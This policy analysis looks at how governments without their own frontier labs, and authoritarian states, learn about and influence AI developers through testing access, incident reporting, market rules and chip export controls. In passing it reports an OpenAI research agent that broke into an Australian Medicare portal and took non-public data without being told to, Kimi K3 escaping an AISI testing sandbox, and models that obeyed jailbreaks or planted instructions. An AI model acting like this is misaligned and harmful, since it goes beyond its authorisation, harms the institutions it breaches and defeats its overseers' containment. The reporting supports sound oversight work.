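Congress can subpoena an American lab, and California can sue one. Most other democracies have no frontier developer within easy reach of their courts, although their hospitals, banks and ministries use the labs' models and attackers can use the same models against them. Their governments have four main ways to learn something or have a say:

- A lab can invite their experts to test a model.
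- The government of the lab's home country can share what it knows.
- They can set conditions for selling a model to their citizens.
- They may control something that labs need, such as the machines for making advanced chips.

Britain has relied mostly on invitations. It is slightly better placed than most because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is American.

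### Britain's access by invitation

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the lab agrees. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 report in which a committee of MPs said the new institute had been unable to test some developers' models. The committee wanted the next government to identify the companies that had refused.

AISI's access then improved. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also seen Fable before its release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

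Days before that statement, the US export order had barred foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, the Financial Times later reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. Then, on September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. The table separates what officials have confirmed about the following weeks from what is known only from press reports.

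| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release | Confirmed. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the US had it |
| AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release | Confirmed by de Zoete and the Cabinet Office |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the White House's request | Some British officials suspected it, but nobody has confirmed it |
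| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until a US review | Politico reported it on September 24, citing a senior US official among others. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph reported it on October 11. The White House and the two labs did not immediately comment |
| AISI is testing the latest models | Confirmed on October 12 by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon |

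Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. AISI's earlier tests could be consistent with that policy if US agencies had gone first each time.

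Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that AISI got its access back after 17 days. But The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed AISI had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. The reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so Narayan's example doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. He was confident that AISI could test the latest models, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking on October 13 whether the unpublished US testing framework stops labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

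Later that month the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money is roughly twice the institute's annual budget, but it doesn't give AISI a right to see any model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said an institute that depends on labs volunteering their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Both quotations come from The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

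On September 4 the chair of the Commons science committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". By December the government had decided to seek an international agreement before passing its own law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

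A British law could bar labs from selling a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. That would help if a lab were reluctant to give AISI access. But if the US government told the lab not to share the model with AISI, the lab could obey both governments only by delaying the British release, and British companies would have to wait for a product that their American competitors already had.

### The Medicare breach

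Australia's government learned about an internal OpenAI model because the model had broken into a government website. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards on public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The dates below are in Australian time and come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

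| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in California) | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | Nobody |
| By August 12 | OpenAI records the breach while reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public | Nobody reads the email that day |
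| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | The agency's cybersecurity team |
| September 15 | The team confirms that the portal has a flaw | |
| About September 19 | | The prime minister's office, the national cyber officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| September 23 | The government discloses the breach | The public |

OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. The company publicly apologised on September 29 (SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026)). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on October 6. He said OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI hadn't sent the email,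 according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

No Australian law appears to have required OpenAI to write sooner. The Privacy Act requires an organisation to report a breach of personal information that it holds if the breach is likely to cause serious harm. That duty would have fallen on Services Australia, and only if the agent had reached personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72 hours, but this duty also falls on the victim, even when another party discovers the incident first.

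Criminal law covers intruders, but it doesn't require them to report themselves. It is also hard to apply to a company whose agent did something nobody told it to do. In October, the government was still considering whether the hack had broken any Australian law.

Suppose Australia had required developers to report such a breach within 72 hours of discovering it. If OpenAI discovered this one on August 12, its report would have been due by August 15, nearly four weeks before the email. The requirement would have made no difference during the 54 days before the discovery, when OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. The law would also need to name an office that reads its messages at once, since the news took nine days to get from a tips inbox to the prime minister's staff.

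So far, OpenAI's practices have changed more than Australian law. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information, and was reviewing its agents' tests going back to November 2025. It had already told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. The government has set up a task force and ordered a rapid review. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Dedicated AI safety legislation may follow in 2027.

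Sam Altman declined to appear at the hearing, and an Australian committee has little power to compel someone in California to attend. Parliament had more success with its own government, where a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November after a senator's request. Most of the dates above come from those documents.

### Selling in Europe

A country that hosts no lab can still decide what companies must do to sell there. The EU, with about 450 million people, is in the strongest position, and its AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market. Companies often follow European rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs more than making one that satisfies the strictest large market. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this the "Brussels effect".

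Suppose a lab earns $50 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and keeps 40% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers. The EU is then worth $4 billion a year to the lab, so it will comply with EU rules if doing so costs $100 million a year. But it may still delay a new model there. If the model would add a tenth to the lab's European revenue, a three-month delay would cost about $100 million. The lab might accept that to avoid a rushed legal review or the risk of a fine of up to $1.5 billion. The delay would cost even less if the lab were short of computing power and could use what it has to serve customers elsewhere.

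Italy used privacy law to get changes from OpenAI in 2023. On March 31 its data protection authority announced that it was ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Four weeks later the service returned with clearer privacy information, an age check, and a form that let people object to the use of their data in training. Italy isn't a huge market, but the law it applied was an EU law, so other European regulators could have done the same.

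Meta, by contrast, said in 2024 that it would not offer its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. That September it released Llama 3.2 under a licence that barred people and companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, but not the text-only ones. The main dispute was about privacy law and training data, not safety tests, but a lab could use the same tactic against the AI Act.

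A lab can withhold a model particularly easily if it sells that model to only a few customers. The Next Web reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks but still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The EU's power to demand access is strongest for models on sale in Europe, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

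Smaller countries have less to bargain with. A country that provides 0.3% of the lab's revenue in the example is worth $60 million a year to it, so the lab would leave if the country imposed a unique set of rules that cost $100 million. Such a country can do better by copying rules the lab already follows elsewhere, because they add little cost.

The lab's own government may also retaliate. In June 2025 Trump ended trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, which fell mostly on American companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later, the day before the first payments were due. A Canadian law on frontier models could provoke the same response, even if the labs were willing to comply.

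### Supplying what the labs need

Frontier AI depends on hardware from several democracies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them.

The Netherlands would find it hard to turn ASML's position into influence over a lab. ASML sells to chipmakers, not to OpenAI, and the machines it has already delivered would keep working for some time. A Dutch export ban would hurt everyone who buys advanced chips, including Dutch companies, and the United States could retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American parts. Threatening a ban is therefore not credible in a dispute over test results.

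Customers also look for other suppliers after a country threatens them. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on selling South Korea three materials used to make chips and displays. South Korea paid its own companies to develop substitutes and bought more from elsewhere. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

A country that can offer labs electricity and land can make milder demands. It could require a lab to provide incident reports as a condition of building a data centre there. The lab might then choose a country that demands less, and governments that want the investment, such as Australia's, may not want to take that risk.

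### Institutes and middle powers working together

Ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch a network of these institutes. Its members have since tested models together. One exercise compared how two released models handled requests in ten languages, which could show whether safeguards work less well in Korean or Swahili than in English.

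Such exercises don't need a lab's permission, because anyone can use a released model. But an institute that gets access to an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement can't freely share its results, and the network has no right to demand access for its members. In July 2026 a South Korean official told MLex that the US government's direct influence over the release of models such as Mythos had caused unease among the leading institutes.

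Pooling could make testing cheaper and better. One institute might specialise in biology and another in attacks on power grids, instead of each hiring a few people for everything. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to act as an "honest broker", since it belongs to neither AI superpower, and to work on ways to identify agents and trace what they do. Such a tool could have helped Services Australia in June. But a pool that depends on American labs can lose its access all at once, just as a single institute can.

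Pooled purchasing might give countries more bargaining power. If one government buys $200 million of services a year from a lab with $50 billion in revenue, it provides 0.4% of that revenue. Ten such governments provide 4%, and together they could insist on a contract that lets their institutes test each new version and requires the lab to report incidents promptly. They would have to agree on the terms and resist separate offers from the lab.

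The EU's joint purchase of Covid vaccines shows the risk of relying on such contracts. The Commission negotiated low prices for all 27 member states, but AstraZeneca delivered only about 30 million of the 120 million doses due in the first quarter of 2021, and the EU had to sue for the rest. A lab under orders from Washington might have a stronger excuse for not delivering, since contracts often release a company from promises that a government stops it from keeping.

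Cooperation among middle powers has become a popular idea. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that democracies should work together on AI so that they don't have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and giant technology companies. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help advance this cooperation.

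Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, when Britain will lead the group. His proposed safeguards include human control of AI systems, openness from developers about risks and incidents, and independent checks on how companies manage those risks. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that AISI is expected to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

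The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover nearly all frontier labs but need both governments' consent. Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A person familiar with the British discussions told Politico that the government may need something closer to a "coalition of the willing" (Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*). Such a group could agree faster, and common reporting rules would spare its members the small-market problem. Without the United States, though, it would have to rely on its members' combined market to make the labs cooperate.

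### Should the host country see a model first?

The American request had a reasonable purpose, because every extra group with access to a model that is good at hacking makes a leak more likely. Nobody knows the real risk, but if each of ten institutes had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

The harm from a leak would depend on what the institutes hold. If testers work on the lab's own servers, a spy who broke into their office could steal test results but not the model. The results can also be dangerous if they list flaws that nobody has fixed. This is a reason for strict security, which AISI needs anyway, and perhaps for letting the United States patch its own systems first.

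The argument weakens as the wait grows longer, because countries use much of the same software. On October 22, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. If American agencies find such a flaw and quietly repair only their own systems, their allies remain exposed. Attackers can also study a repair to work out what the flaw was. In November, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools.

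The United States also loses something by excluding AISI, because if AISI and its American counterpart both test a model, one may notice what the other missed. AISI has a much larger budget than the American centre and has kept publishing test results. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than the American centre.

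Other democracies have a strong claim to be told about dangers to their own people, but this doesn't entitle them to access every model as soon as the United States does, let alone to a copy of the weights. A fixed head start of perhaps two weeks for the United States would address most of its stated concern, as long as trusted allies got access afterward without having to ask again. There is much less reason to delay news of an incident. Services Australia, for example, could have repaired its portal without access to the model that broke into it.

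## AI developers under authoritarian governments

Australia learned about the Medicare breach because OpenAI sent an email, and its legislators could question an OpenAI executive because the company does business there and cares about its reputation. If the agent had belonged to a lab in Hangzhou, that lab might never have notified Australia. China matters most among authoritarian countries because its labs, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI and Alibaba, are the closest rivals to American labs.

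A democratic government can't do much to enforce a disclosure law against a company with no staff or assets in its territory. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what it did with Italians' personal data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data but couldn't send anyone to inspect its servers.

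Chinese law may also stop a developer that wants to cooperate. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It is debatable whether the European AI Office counts as such a body, but a Chinese company that received one of the office's questionnaires in August would have been wise to ask the Chinese government before sending anything from its logs.

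The Chinese government can learn much more about China's AI developers than foreign governments can. But voters can't remove the officials who receive this information, and no independent court or newspaper can expose how they use it. Information that helps these officials identify dangerous models may also help them censor harmless ones.

### Launching a chatbot in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion, which in practice includes any general chatbot, has to go through roughly these steps:

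1. The company tests the model. A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, asks for a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
2. It also tests refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.
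3. The company sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with information about its training data and its list of banned keywords. Officials can run their own tests.
4. If the national CAC accepts the application, it adds the service to a public list. By the end of 2024 the list had 302 entries.
5. The company separately registers its algorithm, including its purpose and how it works.

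The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could subvert state power. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were testing models from companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. An employee of one company said that a team came to its office to do the audit, and that the model failed the first time and took months to pass. In effect, companies need a licence before release, a requirement that no Western government has openly adopted for frontier models.

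However, most of the 31 risks concern politics, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. The 2024 document also tells developers to be careful about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for any of these. Recent enforcement also seems to concentrate on content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this year's stricter enforcement partly to rules on labelling AI-generated material. The CAC penalised services including Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations, according to Mills's *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (2026).

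The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops or uses but doesn't offer to the public. A Chinese lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers therefore doesn't have to register it, much as a Californian lab that does the same doesn't have to publish a transparency report.

### What the state can ask for afterwards

Once a service is running, Article 19 of the measures lets inspectors require an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithm. Other laws apply beyond public services. The Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security bodies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. American agencies can also compel companies to hand over data, but companies there can contest an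 order before an independent judge, and Chinese companies have no comparable protection.

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever at least three full members work, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions it needs. In a state-owned company, this organisation discusses major decisions. In a private one, its formal job is to guide the company to obey the law and to lead groups such as the trade union, so its existence doesn't prove that the Party runs the lab. But it gives officials a contact inside who can informally tell them things.

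The Chinese state also holds small stakes in some technology companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. Like the American government's golden share in US Steel, such a stake gives the state far more influence than its size suggests, but Chinese legislators cannot hold hearings on how the director votes.

Officials can influence staff too. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. This makes it harder for researchers at Chinese labs to speak freely to foreign colleagues, let alone blow the whistle abroad.

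Even information about flaws in other people's software can be difficult to share. Under rules from 2021, someone in China who finds an unpublished flaw may tell the foreign maker of the software but no other foreign organisation. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business because the company had not promptly told the ministry about Log4Shell, a severe flaw that one of its engineers had reported to the software's maintainers. A Chinese lab whose model discovers a similar flaw will consider this case when deciding whom to tell.

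### Models as controlled exports

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) counts 23 that involve AI. The draft would restrict the export of core technology, including weights and source code, for models trained on "important data" that have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. Moonshot's Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own foreign servers might get a licence automatically.

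ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that from the day of the announcement, before the rule was final, exporters had to register any transfer of the 40 technologies in advance, including transfers already under way. No earlier revision of the list had required this. ChinaTalk thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

The commerce ministry said the controls would prevent misuse by malicious groups and keep AI under human control. The controls would also keep valuable technology in the country, and that motive is hard to separate from the stated ones. In January 2026 the ministry had said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with export rules.

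Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and exports involving open-source AI would get simpler procedures. Moonshot could keep publishing weights for AISI to download, but it might need to register or get a licence before lending AISI an unreleased model. If Beijing later narrowed the exemption, democracies would lose their best way to examine Chinese AI.

### What Beijing knows, and what it worries about

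The table shows what the rules allow officials to do. Outsiders can't tell how often officials use these powers on frontier labs, or whether they have staff who understand the labs' answers.

| Kind of information | How Beijing can learn it | How a democratic government can |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of a released model | Registration tests and later inspections | Its own tests, especially if the weights are public |
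| Training data | Registration files and follow-up questions | Whatever the company publishes |
| Incidents | Reports of serious cyber incidents, and requests to the company | The damage, if it crosses the border, or a warning from Beijing |
| Unreleased models | Requests, state shareholders and Party members; no known routine report | Intelligence |
| Computing power | Company and electricity records | Chip sales, cloud rentals and satellite images |

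Beijing's concerns about AI go beyond censorship. According to a Reuters story carried in Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a safety framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 already said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control". Mills reports that a third version, published in September 2026, extends to agents and open-source models.

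A policy from May 2026 is more practical. It requires agent developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the Reuters story. Officials are also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. In July the South China Morning Post reported on a state-led safety benchmark for Chinese models, which would address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations (Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*).

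These duties resemble the October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, and Chinese and American labs could use much of the same monitoring software to meet them. The two countries differ more in who checks compliance. China relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and hasn't proposed independent monitors inside labs. People outside the state can't easily find out whether a Chinese lab failed an assessment, or why.

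### Testing weights that anyone can download

Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so a foreign government can run the models on its own computers, retrain them and read their internal states without asking the lab. In this respect AISI has better access to Kimi K3 than it had to Mythos 5.1.

The American centre, then called CAISI, published its first large study of DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on it were also 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as evidence against relying on foreign AI.

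In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a smaller gap. CAISI used some unpublished problems, which makes it less likely that the model had been trained on the test questions. But CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American technology, so its comparisons would be more convincing if a body in another country repeated them. It also has not published since June, which makes it harder to know whether the gap has narrowed.

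AISI has found that Chinese models can misbehave in the same way as American ones. Reuters reported that Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of an AISI testing sandbox in August. The finding is useful, but anyone could already download K3 by then.

Downloaded weights also don't reveal how Moonshot uses its unreleased models, what it told the CAC, or whether its website runs the same version. The model's safeguards matter less than a closed product's because users can remove them or add new ones. This openness lets criminals misuse Chinese models, but it can also help victims of attacks. The Standard reports that Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July attack, which involved an American model, after more restricted American models proved less useful.

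### Market rules and intelligence

A Chinese lab that wants foreign customers has to accept some foreign rules. Italy's competition authority was more successful with DeepSeek than its data protection authority had been. The competition authority closed its investigation in January 2026 after the company made binding commitments to warn users more clearly that its chatbot's answers could be wrong.

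In May 2025, Ireland's data protection authority fined ByteDance's TikTok €530 million, mainly over transfers of Europeans' data to China. TikTok had told the inquiry for years that it didn't store this data on servers in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had found some there. The authority could fine TikTok because the company had offices and revenue in Europe, but the authority had still relied on TikTok's word about servers it couldn't visit. Regulators would find it even harder to investigate or fine a lab that only publishes weights and earns nothing in Europe.

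Intelligence agencies can get information that regulators can't, but the public has trouble judging their findings. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services and had tried to use shell companies to get restricted chips. The official published no evidence. Democratic governments could reduce this problem by giving the evidence to a legislative committee and stating publicly how confident they are in the findings.

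### Counting chips

A government that knows how many advanced chips a lab can use can estimate the largest model the lab could train. The United States also tries to limit that number. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to sell certain chips to China. It caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen their customers to prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

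The licensing records that Brian Mast released in November show how this worked. Democrats Gregory Meeks and Elizabeth Warren had demanded such information from the Commerce Department in December 2025 (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025).

- **Requests and approvals.** The 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that Commerce approved were about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies asked to sell.
- **Buyers.** Alibaba got 75,000 and Tencent 150,000, as The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports. Both are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties.
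- **Risk.** Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to a Turkish report, *Brian Mast, Çin'e 879 binden fazla Nvidia ve AMD çip ihracatı onayını* (2026). The released document itself mentioned press reports of diversion risks at three of the companies that might install the chips.

The records show only which exports were approved. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) notes that the records list the approved orders as "not shipped", and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chips to China. If all 879,000 chips had arrived and worked together, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could have reached California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days. Nobody would train a model that way, but the figure gives some idea of how much computing power Commerce was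 willing to let companies sell.

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* sets out the main positions on whether to sell chips to China at all. Some think that sales would make Chinese companies depend on American suppliers, and that controls encourage China to develop its own chips. Others reply that China already wants to be self-sufficient, so sales would only help it through a shortage. Strict controls also leave a government with less information, because it can count Nvidia's exports from the seller's records but has to guess how many chips Huawei makes.

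### The rule on renting computing power

Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could often rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as controls on China tightened.

The Commerce Department's rule on remote access, released on November 16, took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the rate assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years to reach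 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold covers projects far smaller than frontier training runs.

Commerce adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, so splitting a job between centres that share work doesn't avoid the rule. A centre that was already renting this much to Chinese companies has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask who the centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a centre doesn't provide enough information, this is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. The rule also applies when someone uses the chips to train a model for a listed customer, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

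Washington could learn a lot from this paperwork, including which Chinese labs rent computing power, how much they rent and where, but it won't learn what they train. Data centre operators can usually see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but not whether the customer is building a weapon or a translation tool. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but most operators may not know enough about their customers' work to check whether the exemption applies.

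The early effects were considerable. Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, and Samsung and TSMC stopped some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

The rule may not survive a lawsuit in its present form, for much the same reason lawyers doubted the Anthropic order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act never became law, so it is unclear whether the Commerce Department has the authority it is using. The department now also claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals.

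### Data centres in the Gulf

Frontier computing is also moving to monarchies that are friendly to Washington, where voters can't remove the rulers. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. Saudi Arabia has a state-backed AI company, Humain.

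The United States controls the supply of chips. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* confirms that advanced chips need a licence for most of the Middle East. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, one company's full allotment could train a model using 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days.

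Commerce hasn't published the detailed conditions, so it is hard to know what would happen if a ruler asked for something they forbid. The new remote-access rule would require a licence if a Gulf data centre rented a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, but Emirati ministries aren't among the customers it lists. The rule also formally removed the Biden administration's January 2025 control on exporting model weights, which nobody had enforced. Commerce would need another legal basis, such as an "is informed" letter, to stop a lab from copying its best model to Abu Dhabi.

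An authoritarian state that hosts a data centre controls the land, the power supply and the police. It could demand customers' data, ask the operator to cut off a critic, threaten to turn off the electricity or, in an extreme case, seize the building. Encryption can protect model weights from a technician who steals a disk, but it helps less if the state can pressure the people who run the system. In 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a law that would let some data centres operate under a foreign country's law. This might reassure customers, but the government could later change the law.

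The risk of surveillance has a precedent. In 2019 Reuters revealed that former American intelligence officers had helped the United Arab Emirates hack the devices of activists and journalists. Three of them later agreed to pay about $1.7 million to resolve criminal charges that included breaking export-control law. The United States could punish its own citizens afterward, but it had no similar power over the officials who chose the targets.

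Washington has some influence while a Gulf data centre project is growing, because it can refuse the next shipment of chips. The project also needs replacements as chips fail or become outdated. A lab can improve its position by keeping its newest weights at home and using the Gulf sites for older models. The United States could require this in its export licences and publish the requirement so that Congress can tell whether anyone enforces it.

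### Labs that refuse customers

Companies can act faster than export agencies. OpenAI blocked access from China to its programming interface in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic argued that such companies may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services under their home country's laws. Anthropic says that cutting off Chinese-linked firms cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue.

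These bans are hard to enforce. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, to train their own models on its answers. If this is right, the bans make copying slower and more expensive but don't prevent it.

The bans also don't consistently separate democracies from other states. Anthropic's rule excludes a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, but Anthropic has taken money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In a 2025 memo to staff that Wired obtained, Dario Amodei acknowledged that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators" and said he wasn't thrilled about it. An elected government might draw the line elsewhere, and would have to defend its choice to voters.

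### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the discussion. Days later, after Xi Jinping visited the White House, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "SI".

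In November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

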